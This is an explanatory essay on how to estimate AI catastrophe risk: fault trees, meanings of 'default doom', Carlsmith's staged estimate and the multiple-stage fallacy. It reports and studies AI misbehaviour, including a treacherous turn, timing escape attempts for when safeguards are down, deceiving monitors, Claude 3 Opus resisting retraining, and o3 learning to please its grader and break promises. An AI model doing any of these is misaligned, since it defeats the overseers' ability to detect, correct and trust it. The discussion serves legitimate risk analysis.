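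Even a complete tree would need probabilities for its events. Engineers can test a thousand valves to estimate how often one fails, and they can compare their estimates for reactors and space shuttles with the accidents that later happened. No AI catastrophe has happened, and Jackson and colleagues point out that the models are meant to prevent the events that would test them.

Some parts of a tree are easier to test. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest measuring how often monitors detect a particular dangerous behaviour in time, and how often people then stop it. Such experiments could replace some guesses with data, although the results might not hold for more capable systems.

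The third difficulty is that a capable AI might look for weak points and time its actions to exploit them, which a mechanical part like a valve can't do. If two safeguards are each out of action 1 percent of the time, independently, both are out of action for about 53 minutes a year. An AI that tried to escape at a random moment would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding both down, but an AI that could tell when they were down could wait until then to try.

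Such an AI would also be a shared cause of failure, since a system clever enough to deceive its monitors is probably also better at disabling the off switch. People can look for weak points too, and a list of cut sets gives them a good place to start even without probabilities. But the risk depends partly on whether they find and fix the weak points before the AI can use them, which can't be determined from data on how often each safeguard fails by chance.

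## What does it mean to call catastrophe the default outcome?

A fault tree starts from a working system and lists the ways it could break. Some people think this is the wrong place to start with AI, because they think catastrophe is the default outcome and humanity will avoid it only by getting something right. But they don't all mean the same thing by "default".

### Five meanings

Suppose a tenant rents a house with a garden, and a neighbour remarks that by default the garden will be a mess when the lease ends. The neighbour could mean any of these:

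- If nobody looks after the garden, weeds will take over.
- If the tenant carries on as now, weeding for ten minutes a month, weeds will take over anyway.
- All things considered, the garden will probably be a mess.
- Of all the ways to arrange plants on that plot, nearly all would look like a mess.
- The landlord will assume that the garden is a mess, and keep the deposit, until the tenant shows otherwise.

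The first claim is true of almost any garden. The third may still be false, because a tenant who wants the deposit back will probably hire a gardener in the last month. The claim about arrangements is true even of the gardens at Versailles, which are tidy because gardeners don't plant at random. Whether the landlord's rule applies depends on the lease, so it could cover a garden that is probably fine.

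Each claim has a counterpart for AI. Calling catastrophe the default might mean that it will happen if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it, or that it will happen if present efforts continue. It might mean that catastrophe is the most probable outcome overall, or that most possible outcomes are catastrophic. Or it might mean that people should assume catastrophe until someone shows that AI is safe.

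### From "without special effort" to "probably"

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* (x-risk is short for existential risk) claims that some superhuman AI systems will probably have goals, that those goals will probably be as bad for people as extinction, and that the systems will be able to achieve them. It explicitly assumes "inaction" as the default, meaning that nobody takes any further special action to reduce the risk. AI Impacts says it assumes this to help people decide whether to act, not because it thinks action is unlikely.

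Someone can therefore accept the whole argument and still expect humanity to survive. Suppose a forecaster thinks that catastrophe would follow in 80 out of 100 futures without a serious effort to prevent it, but in only 10 out of 100 with one, and that there is a 90 percent chance people will make that effort. In the 10 futures without a serious effort she expects 8 catastrophes, and in the other 90 she expects 9. Her overall estimate is 17 percent, although she agrees that catastrophe is likely if nobody tries to prevent it.

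It isn't always clear what counts as special effort. Companies have commercial reasons to build AI that does what customers ask, so some work on alignment would happen even if nobody worried about catastrophe.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom titled a chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence* "Is the default outcome doom?" His argument combines three ideas. The first AI to far surpass humans could gain a decisive lead over everyone else. Almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. And an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources, including the ones people need to live. Bostrom concludes that such an AI may shape the future, could easily have goals unlike ours, and would probably have reasons to gather resources without limit. Because this conclusion relies on "may" and "could easily", it supports treating catastrophe as a serious possibility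 but doesn't show that catastrophe is more likely than not.

Bostrom then argues that testing would not catch a misaligned AI that understood its situation, because it would behave well during the tests and turn on people only once they could no longer stop it. He calls this the treacherous turn. His default therefore includes the testing that a sensible developer would do anyway.

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explains how he gets from claims about defaults to a claim about probability. He argues that AI able to do all the hard sciences at a human level won't value human survival, "as a strong default, absent alignment breakthroughs", and that developers will by default make it powerful enough to kill everyone. Since a breakthrough could change this, he adds the premise that breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination are very unlikely to come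 in time, before concluding that catastrophe is very likely. A reader who expects a breakthrough can therefore accept his claims about defaults and still reject his conclusion.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, everyone will die. This is a stronger claim than saying that catastrophe will follow if nobody works on alignment, since companies already do. The prediction still depends on someone building a superintelligence this way, which Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to prevent.

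The same condition matters in *P(doom|AGI) is high* (Colbourn, 2023), a much-discussed forum post whose title refers to the probability of catastrophe given artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at all intellectual work. Colbourn puts this probability at about 90 percent and thinks "the default is doom". But he told a commenter that he was reasonably optimistic that people could stop building AGI. If there were an even chance of that, the overall risk from AGI would be 45 percent, and catastrophe would not be the most probable outcome.

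### Who has to prove what?

Colbourn was puzzled that many people who take the risk seriously put it at only 1 to 10 percent given AGI, and he wanted to know what happens in the other 90 to 99 percent of cases. In the comments he complained that staged estimates such as Carlsmith's assume "we're fine by default" and then list what would need to go wrong.

Multiplying the probabilities of the stages does not itself assume this, since the product is high if every stage is very likely. But Colbourn has a point about any catastrophes that a list of stages leaves out. Someone who expects things to work out may also give each stage a lower probability without noticing.

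A commenter replied that calling doom the default needs an argument too. Colbourn names four unsolved problems: specifying the right goals for an AI, making sure it adopts them, preventing misuse, and coordinating the many parties that will have powerful AI. Each is a separate route to catastrophe only if leaving it unsolved would make catastrophe likely even when the other three are solved. The commenter couldn't find an argument for that. Colbourn answered that obviously nobody had come close to solving any of the four, which may be true but doesn't show that failing at just one would be fatal.

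He also offered up to $1,000 for a detailed technical argument that the risk given AGI is 10 percent or less. The commenter thought this unfair, because there was no such argument for a figure above 10 percent either.

Colbourn's post makes a separate claim, that AI companies now have to prove their products safe. This could be right even if catastrophe is improbable. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent might well want proof of safety before a company goes ahead, because the harm would be so great, just as regulators want trials of a new drug that will probably be harmless. Such a rule settles who has to provide evidence, and people who disagree completely about the probability of catastrophe can still support it.

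### Antipredictions

Even if most possible outcomes are catastrophic, that doesn't by itself show that catastrophe is likely, because the outcomes may not be equally probable. In 2008 Yudkowsky described a television interview with a man who planned to play a new Australian lottery. Asked about his chances, the man said "Fifty-fifty", because either he would win or he wouldn't.

The man had divided the possibilities into winning and losing and given each a probability of one half. But if players choose 6 numbers out of 45, for example, only one of the 8,145,060 possible combinations wins.

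Yudkowsky called "You won't win" an antiprediction, because it only denies that the outcome will fall inside one tiny target. It may sound like a bold prediction that needs special evidence because people pay so much attention to that target. Another of his examples was the claim that aliens, if we ever meet them, won't have a sense of humour. That sounds oddly specific to a human, but he thought it merely placed aliens outside the small group of possible minds that find things funny.

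In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Bensinger applies this reasoning to AI. He imagines picking at random from all the plans that would achieve some extremely ambitious technical goal, such as inventing a fast computer emulation of a human brain. He argues that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone, because plans are more likely to succeed if they also gather resources and remove threats. He thinks current methods are on track to produce AI that is more like such a random plan than like the plans of very clever humans. If he is right, a good future is like the winning ticket, and knowing little about AI is no reason to give that future a 50 percent chance.

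Success can be likely even when there are many more ways to fail. This is true of rocket launches, and Bensinger himself points out that NASA usually succeeds. Its engineers aim at success and know a great deal about rockets. His argument therefore also depends on the premise that AI developers can't aim well enough at a good outcome.

Aryeh Englander raised another difficulty in a conversation with Yudkowsky that Bensinger quotes. Yudkowsky had said that someone who is unsure how rockets work should not expect theirs to land on target. Englander accepted that such uncertainty doesn't lower the risk, but he was also unsure whether building AI is like launching a rocket. Suppose a forecaster gives 60 percent weight to a theory on which the risk is 95 percent, and 40 percent weight to one on which it is 10 percent. The combined risk is 61 percent.

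Yudkowsky replied that some people will be optimistic however bad the situation is, so anyone who gives weight to their views could never notice that humanity was doomed. That is a good reason not to weight theories by how many people hold them, but it doesn't justify ignoring the rival theory altogether. In this example, the forecaster would have to give that theory less than 6 percent weight to keep the combined risk above 90 percent.

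### Does training pick minds at random?

Counting combinations gives the odds of winning a lottery because every combination is equally likely to be drawn. Getting a probability from the claim that most possible AI systems would be catastrophic also requires a measure, which is a rule for how much weight each possible system gets. Many rules are possible, and they can give very different probabilities.

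One of Yudkowsky's own antipredictions shows how much the choice of scale matters. He argued that if an AI improves itself explosively, it will probably take either less than a week or more than a century, because the range in between is not very wide. He was using a scale on which each step is ten times as long as the one before. About 61 such steps separate the Planck time, a tiny unit used in physics, from the age of the universe, and the range from six days to 160 years covers only four of them, or 7 percent. On an ordinary scale from zero to 160 years, the same range covers more than 99.9 percent. Yudkowsky called this version of the argument naive, but any version needs a reason to prefer one scale to the other.

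Commenters raised similar doubts at the time. One pointed out that we can't tell from a list of conceivable minds which of them anyone could build. Another thought that humour might be common among alien minds after all, because useful traits tend to recur.

The obvious objection is that AI training doesn't pick minds at random. Developers choose the data, reward some behaviour and discard systems that turn out badly. Bensinger concedes in a footnote that neither random plans nor human ones approximate machine learning systems particularly well. He argues that people trust plans because the plans they know are weak or come from human brains, and that neither will be true of powerful AI.

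People also disagree about how closely an AI's values must match ours to avoid catastrophe. AI Impacts notes that people already differ a good deal in what they value, and that an imperfectly trained AI might still fall within the range of human variation. The commenter who replied to Colbourn quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks there are many plausible ways for an AI to care a little about the civilisation that created it. If a little concern is enough to keep people alive, the range of safe values is much wider than the comparison to a lottery ticket suggests. Colbourn, however, thinks a superintelligence would have to be perfectly aligned.

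### Alignment by default

Some people go further and argue that ordinary training produces acceptable alignment by default. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, a late 2025 post by agarriga, argues that this is basically what we now see. The classic worry was that training an AI harder on an imperfect measure of success would give it values that people don't share. Companies have greatly increased this kind of training, but according to the post, the models have just become better at doing what their developers intend. The post compares them to the world's smartest 12-year-old, very nice and a bit naive.

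*Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* discusses awkward cases, including Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model that resisted retraining in experiments. The post treats this partly as a good sign, because the model was resisting attempts to make it harmful. But such resistance is reassuring only if the model's values are good, since a model with bad values could resist correction in the same way.

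Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026), an essay by Harry Law, offers an explanation for the good behaviour. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of promises, accusations, excuses and justifications. Law argues that a system can't learn to use these without also picking up strong tendencies to follow human norms. In a passage that the newsletter *Monday AI Radar 22* quotes, he concludes that "the default expectation should be partial alignment". In effect, he proposes a different measure that gives most of the weight to minds like ours in this respect.

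Bensinger had already argued against this kind of inference. A system can predict clouds without being a cloud, and it could likewise become very good at imitating people without being much like them inside. And while partial alignment may be enough for a chatbot, Colbourn thinks it would be fatal in a superintelligence.

Good behaviour by current models is stronger evidence that they are aligned if a misaligned model would struggle to fake it. Suppose we initially think a model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and that an aligned model always passes our tests. If a misaligned model would pass half the time, a pass lowers the probability of misalignment from 50 percent to 33. If it would pass nine times out of ten, a pass lowers the probability only to 47 percent. Current models probably aren't very good at hiding misalignment, so their good behaviour is real evidence about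 them. It is weaker evidence about future models, which may be much better at hiding it. Colbourn thinks current models are safe only because they are weak. In October 2026, METR, an evaluation group, agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low and also gave limited capability as the main reason.

### What training has produced so far

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, wrote in *Apollo Update May 2026* that two questions are central to its work. The first is whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default, and the second is whether training against such preferences will fail. The first is close to the question of what happens without special effort, while the second is about whether that effort works.

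*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides some of the best evidence on the first question. It examines reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model could learn to do the tasks as its developers intend, or to do whatever it believes the grader will reward. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards only what the developers want.

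To tell them apart, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained them on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers. One copy learned that its grader preferred a certain style of computer code while its users or developers preferred another. The other copy learned the reverse. If the first copy used the style in 70 percent of its answers and the second in 40 percent, the "grader gap" would be 30 points. A model that followed its users or developers would have a negative gap.

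Højmark and colleagues applied this test at several stages of a single training run of OpenAI's o3 model, and the gap tended to grow over the run. When they set users against developers and left the grader out, the gap stayed small. The model was therefore becoming more sensitive to the grader specifically, not to authority in general.

They found the same pattern with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then couldn't finish its task without it. What the model thought the grader rewarded had much more effect on whether it kept its promise in the late version of o3 than in the early one. To check the method, they also tested a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

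OpenAI had given this version of o3 no safety training, so the result mainly shows what happens without special effort. It is evidence against the idea that learning from human writing is enough to keep a model aligned through any amount of later training. But the model changed in a direction that one could have predicted from how it was rewarded, so the outcome of training doesn't seem to be random either. A goal of pleasing a grader is also very different from a goal of taking over the world, although a model that is honest only when it expects a reward for honesty might stop being honest when nobody is grading it.

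The effect doesn't appear in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Something about o3 or its training, such as the amount of reinforcement learning, may explain the difference, but two models are too few to tell.

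Other researchers are trying to work out in general which traits spread. Suppose that 10 out of 100 answers show some trait, and that these answers score 1.5 points on average while the others score 1. If each round of training makes answers more common in proportion to their scores, the trait's share rises to 14 percent after one round and 86 percent after ten. The trait can spread even if the grader doesn't reward it directly, as long as it tends to occur with something the grader does reward. It can't spread this way if no answer shows it at the start.

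This is a simple case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on small language models, using a trait that was linked to good answers but earned no reward itself. It found that the equation tracked the trait's spread very well.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) develops a similar framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. If 1,000 practice tasks are spread evenly across 10 settings, a habit that helps in only one setting gets about 100 chances to earn a reward, but if they are spread across 500 settings, it gets about two. Working out what the grader rewards could help in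 all 1,000 tasks either way. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, reached the same hypothesis with a simple mathematical model, in which enough variety made reward-seeking win even when it started very rare.

If the prediction is right, it matters for the present course, because developers are using more reinforcement learning and have good reasons to make it varied. But developers can also choose what to reward. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to show traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction in realistic situations. On most of more than 50 alignment tests, these models did better than models given the same amount of training without this focus. The training may have taught them good values or what graders of alignment tests like to see. Applying the contrastive method before and after the training could help to tell which.

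## Why think catastrophe needs many things to go wrong?

An AI system with a goal its developers did not intend, such as pleasing its grader, is still a long way from taking over the world. People who favour the conjunctive framing think that most dangerous-looking futures turn out safely somewhere along that way. For AI systems to take power from humanity, they say, five things have to happen:

1. The systems are capable enough to take over.
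2. They have goals that conflict with ours.
3. They act on those goals by seeking power.
4. They escape detection and correction.
5. They defeat organised human resistance.

If all five are necessary, humanity avoids a takeover whenever any one fails. The case is therefore only as strong as the claim that each is necessary.

### Is each condition necessary?

AI systems could take over only if they were capable enough, and people disagree about how capable that is. Katja Grace argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that being somewhat smarter than any human would not be enough, because most human power comes from knowledge and tools that people have built up and shared. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the oceans. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people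 several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann.

This is a good reason to doubt that a single, slightly superhuman system could suddenly overpower everyone, but a weaker reason to doubt that a million copies could. Grace's own best guess is that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating.

The second condition is necessary in some form, but the conflict may not have to be constant. RohanS (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, thinks AI systems will probably keep doing roughly what their developers and users intend in the vast majority of cases, even once they are superintelligent. He still puts the risk from misalignment in such a world above 10 percent, because of the rare exceptions. For example, a system might behave well in nearly every task but badly when it helps train its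 successor. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that most of the risk comes from systems that consistently have large-scale unintended goals, although rare failures make such systems more likely. If either is right, a forecaster who asks only whether AI systems usually have good goals will miss some of the danger.

A system with a conflicting goal also has to pursue it in a way that causes catastrophe, and Grace gives two reasons why it might not. First, a system can work towards a goal without using every possible means. An AI that runs a supermarket chain might forecast demand and plan new shops without ever considering whether to manipulate everyone's brains. Second, taking over may be a poor way to achieve most goals. Grace would like some good romance, and ruling the universe might help, but it would take far too many resources and be too difficult to be worth trying.

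Grace accepts that a takeover would be easier for an AI than for her. Whether it would be easy enough depends on how capable the AI is and how well people can resist, so the third condition becomes more likely as the first and fifth do. In 2022 she also imagined a future in which customers mostly wanted systems that turn one thing into another, such as a description into a picture, and had little use for systems that pursue outcomes. That future has become less plausible. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents already in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Still, an agent that finishes a long programming task may not seek power.

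The fourth condition is easier to meet than it sounds. To stop a dangerous system, people have to both detect the problem and correct it, so the condition is met if either step fails. A company might know that its system is misbehaving but keep it running because too much depends on it.

Carlsmith gives the best reason to expect correction. If AI systems improve gradually, early failures will probably be small enough to contain, and people will learn from them. Companies may recall products, and governments may pass laws or sign treaties. Countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power after several accidents, and people have largely refrained from cloning humans. But Carlsmith also describes how correction could fail. AI might improve too quickly for anyone to learn much, careful companies might fall behind careless ones, and a misaligned system might behave well for years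 after its release while it waits for a better opportunity.

Detection can be slow too, even when the evidence is in a company's own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, after a first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The models had been told that the tests were simulations without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, so these were not attempts to take over anything.

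Finally, AI systems would have to defeat any organised resistance, but they may never face any. Carlsmith points out that a misaligned system could gain much of its power peacefully, by providing services people want to buy. It could also make so many copies of itself that removing them would mean shutting down the internet. People might then decide to share power with it, though he doubts that this arrangement would be stable.

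### Catastrophes that skip some of the conditions

Some catastrophes don't involve a takeover by AI systems. A dictator could use obedient AI to watch the population, run the administration and command the army, so that he no longer needs the cooperation of people who might otherwise overthrow him. A small group could use AI to design a virus that kills nearly everyone. In both cases the AI has to be capable, but it can have the goals its users intended. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide to Anthropic's latest risk report, explains that the company assesses chemical and biological weapons separately from misalignment.

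Humanity could also lose control gradually. Companies that let AI make their decisions might outcompete those that don't, and governments might do the same to keep up with other countries. As AI does more of the work, people lose the leverage that striking gives them, and governments that no longer depend on their citizens' labour and taxes have less reason to listen to them. This could happen in full view, without any AI system having to hide anything or win a fight, and perhaps without any having to seek power.

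These catastrophes also depend on certain conditions. The dictator has to get hold of the AI and keep it, for instance, and gradual disempowerment becomes permanent only if nobody reverses it. One can make a conjunctive case about each of them, but showing that a takeover is unlikely is not enough to show that catastrophe is unlikely.

Carlsmith says his report leaves out cases where AI gives the wrong people power and cases where misaligned systems cause a catastrophe without seeking power.

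### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith's six conditions divide up the route to a takeover differently, starting with whether anyone can build the relevant systems by 2070. These are his original probabilities, with the number of futures out of 1,000 that remain on course for catastrophe after each one:

| Condition | Probability if the earlier ones hold | Futures left |
|---|---|---|
| The systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 650 |
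| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 520 |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones | 40% | 208 |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 135 |
| This grows into the disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% | 54 |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 51 |

None of these conditions is very unlikely. Carlsmith gets a low total because several uncertain things have to happen together. His reason for the fifth figure, for example, is that the world can suffer a trillion dollars of damage without humanity coming close to losing control. A trillion dollars is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and he notes an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States 16 times as much.

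He was unsure of these figures. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood, and when he entered the highest probabilities he found reasonable, he got about 40 percent. He later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent, and he must have become more worried about something besides faster progress in AI. Even if the first condition were certain, his other five figures would give only about 8 percent.

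### Carlsmith's defence of stages

Carlsmith knew about the multiple-stage fallacy. He worried, among other things, that people may be reluctant to give any condition a very high probability, so that every extra condition lowers the overall probability. The same problem may also affect the 2.6 percent estimate by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog.

Carlsmith replied that some claims do need many conditions to hold, and that leaving such a claim whole can also mislead, by hiding how many there are. Suppose someone hears about a border clash and guesses that it has a 5 percent chance of ending in nuclear war. Asked about each step, the same person might give a 20 percent chance that the clash starts a war, a 20 percent chance that the war draws in a nuclear power, and a 10 percent chance that this power then uses its weapons. These multiply to 0.4 percent. The first guess may have been too high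 because the person pictured the whole story at once and never asked how it might stop. The separate figures could also be too low, but that wouldn't show that a single overall guess is better.

Carlsmith wrote his appendix to reduce the biases that come from splitting an argument into stages. It restates the argument with three conditions instead of six, and in terms of survival as well as catastrophe. The six-step survival version gives the chance that humanity escapes catastrophe at each step, if it has not already escaped. These chances are 35, 20, 60, 35, 60 and 5 percent, which together again give about a 95 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe.

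He doubted that the exercise did much to remove his own biases, since he was already used to thinking in six steps, but it may help other people more. For example, a reader who accepted a 40 percent chance of the fifth condition might hesitate to accept a 60 percent chance of recovering from a trillion-dollar AI disaster, although the two estimates are equivalent.

### When one condition does most of the work

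Humanity can depend mainly on one layer of protection even when a long list makes it seem to have many. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic makes eight main claims to support its view that the risk from misalignment is low. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

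In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

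The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

The reason a risk is low matters, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a model is capable enough to take over, and that if it is, the chances of the other four conditions are 50, 80, 60 and 50 percent, each assuming the ones before. The risk of a takeover is then 0.12 percent, or about 1 in 800. The first condition reduces the risk by a factor of 100, and the other four together reduce it by a factor of about eight. If a later model has a 90 percent chance of being capable enough and the other figures stay the same, the risk rises to 11 percent. The other figures may rise too, because a more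 capable model is probably better at avoiding detection.

The limits of AI models' abilities are becoming a weaker protection against catastrophe. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that AI models complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. That length rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours by November 2026, when measured on new, harder tasks. It now doubles about every 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase in a year. Many of the skills that long programming tasks require, such as planning and recovering from mistakes, would also help an AI overpower humanity, though finishing such tasks doesn't show that it could.

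Limited capability is also getting harder to demonstrate. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and its best task-based tests of automated AI research are no longer very informative because the models do so well on them. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

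### If all five conditions are necessary

If a takeover needs all five conditions, people can prevent it by reliably blocking any one of them. They could survive without solving alignment, for example, if they always noticed dangerous systems in time and switched them off.

A takeover could still be probable. If each condition had a 90 percent chance of holding, given the earlier ones, the risk would be 59 percent. A low estimate requires evidence that at least some of the conditions are doubtful. The gaps Grace identified provide some, but she concluded only that she didn't see how anyone could think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely. She still considered the risk a reasonable concern.

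Even a well-supported low estimate would cover only takeovers. If the risk of catastrophe were 5 percent from takeover, 3 percent from misuse and 4 percent from gradual disempowerment, with no overlap, the total would be 12 percent. Most of that risk would come from futures in which not all five conditions held.

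## When is multiplying stages a mistake?

Carlsmith and others estimate the risk by dividing it into stages and multiplying the stages' probabilities together. Many people who expect catastrophe distrust this method, and their usual example comes from American politics.

### Trump's six stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver, who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, argued in "Trump's Six Stages of Doom" that Donald Trump would have to get through six stages to win the Republican nomination for president. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists Silver's names for them: free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and endgame. Trump had to stay popular in a crowded field, survive a closer look from voters, do well in the first two states, keep winning as rivals dropped out, collect enough delegates, and defeat any attempt by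 party leaders to stop him at the end.

Silver gave him about a 50 percent chance at each stage. Multiplying six of these gives 1 in 64, or roughly 2 percent.

By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures for the last two implied a 25 percent chance of the nomination, which Trump went on to win. Betting markets at the time put his chance at about 75 percent.

One surprising result doesn't prove that a 2 percent forecast was wrong, since events with a 2 percent chance should happen 1 time in 50. Yudkowsky accepted that a low estimate might have been reasonable in August. He objected to the 25 percent chance that Silver's figures implied for Trump once he had got through four of the six stages. By March, hardly anyone thought Trump would probably lose after getting that far.

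The comparison is a little unfair to Silver, because traders in the markets knew how Trump had passed the four stages, while a forecaster in August had to allow for him passing them narrowly as well as easily. But the gap between 25 and 75 percent is large, and Silver's later forecasts suggest that he was slow to change his mind. Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) quotes Silver's list: 2 percent in August, 5 in September, 6 in November, about 7 in early December, and 12 or 13 in early January.

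No state had voted by early January, so at least four stages still lay ahead. A 12.5 percent chance of passing four stages implies about 59 percent for each, so months of strong polls had raised Silver's estimate for each stage by only about nine points from 50 percent. The markets' figure in March implies about 87 percent for each of the last two. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, in December he added a note to his article saying that the most difficult hurdles were still to come.

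Silver later blamed his early mistakes mostly on not having used a statistical model. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes him as writing that 2 or 5 percent had been too low but that 10 or 15 percent would have been entirely appropriate. Fairly small changes to the stage probabilities would have been enough to reach that range. Six stages at 50 percent each give about 1.6 percent, while six at 71 percent give about 13 percent.

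NECSI, a research institute that studies complex systems, criticised Silver for treating the stages like six independent coin tosses. It also pointed out that every candidate faces difficulties. There were 17 major candidates, and if each had faced six hurdles like Trump's, their chances would have added up to only 27 percent, although one of them was almost certain to win. To argue that Trump's hurdles were higher than the others', Silver would have needed to compare the candidates instead of listing only Trump's problems.

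### Three ways to get too low a number

Yudkowsky had been warning against this style of reasoning under the name "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". In 2016 he renamed it the multiple-stage fallacy and used Silver's forecast to explain three errors behind it.

The most important mistake is updating too little on the earlier stages. Suppose a jar contains only red beans, only green beans or only blue beans, and each is equally likely. Someone draws 100 beans. The chance that all 100 are blue is 1/3, because once the first bean is blue, the other 99 are certain to be blue too.

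A person who forgot this and multiplied 1/3 by itself 100 times would get a number with 47 zeros after the decimal point. Few people would make that mistake, but a milder version is easy to make. Suppose someone realises that a blue bean makes more blue beans likely, and puts the chance that each later bean is blue at 90 percent. The product is about 1 in 100,000. Even 99 percent gives only 12 percent, a little over a third of the right answer. With a long list, a forecaster can update in the right direction at every step and still end up far too low.

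Silver's stages, like the beans, were dependent on one another. Morris (2016) recalls that Silver's team compared Trump to Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, earlier candidates whose support had quickly faded. Each stage Trump passed made this comparison less convincing and should have raised the estimate of his chances at all the remaining stages. Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* also traces the mistake to ignoring this dependence.

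Silver certainly knew about conditional probability. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people change their minds much more when they see something surprising than when they only imagine it. In August, Silver probably imagined that Trump had reached the spring but was still the weak candidate Silver already believed him to be, and estimated his chances on that basis.

Another error is to overlook other ways of reaching the result. Silver's last stage was a fight at the end of the contest, but Arbital points out that the fight never happened because Trump had already won enough delegates. Leaving that stage out would have doubled Silver's estimate to 3 percent. Yudkowsky didn't think this error mattered much in Silver's case, though he had often seen it elsewhere.

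The remaining error is to give every stage a middling number. Suppose a cautious forecaster never goes above 80 percent for anything uncertain. Five stages then give at most 33 percent, ten give 11, and twenty give 1, whatever the forecast is about. Someone who wants a low answer can get one by adding stages.

Yudkowsky thought people who had read about overconfidence were especially prone to this mistake. The markets' figure in March implied about a 90 percent chance that Trump would collect the delegates and an 80 percent chance that he would then win at the convention. Yudkowsky thought that without a market supporting them, those numbers would have sounded reckless to anyone who had learned that things people call 90 percent certain often fail to happen.

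One commenter was much more worried about the opposite problem, overconfidence from relying on crude models. But both problems can occur in the same forecast. Someone who multiplies twenty stages at 80 percent each is modest about every stage, yet ends up 99 percent sure that the event won't happen.

### Why good forecasters still do it

Multiplication itself is still valid, because the chain rule is a theorem. If the product is too low, at least one of the conditional probabilities is too low or at least one of the stages isn't needed, and a critic should be able to say which.

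Several people made this complaint about Yudkowsky's text, saying that calling the method a fallacy made it easy to dismiss a list of stages without finding anything wrong with it. Another commenter, who had taken part in a large forecasting tournament called the Good Judgment Project, remembered its best forecasters using stages all the time.

Their main example was Yudkowsky's criticism of Jeff Kaufman, who had estimated the chance of success for cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Yudkowsky called the estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy but didn't say which of its numbers were wrong. Kaufman, who blogs as jefftk, answered in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

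He had in fact used conditional probabilities, and explained this in a footnote. For example, his figure for the cryonics company going out of business covered only futures in which society had not already collapsed. He had also tried to imagine what success at the earlier stages would mean, and thought it unlikely that simulating the frozen person would be too expensive, because a world that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers.

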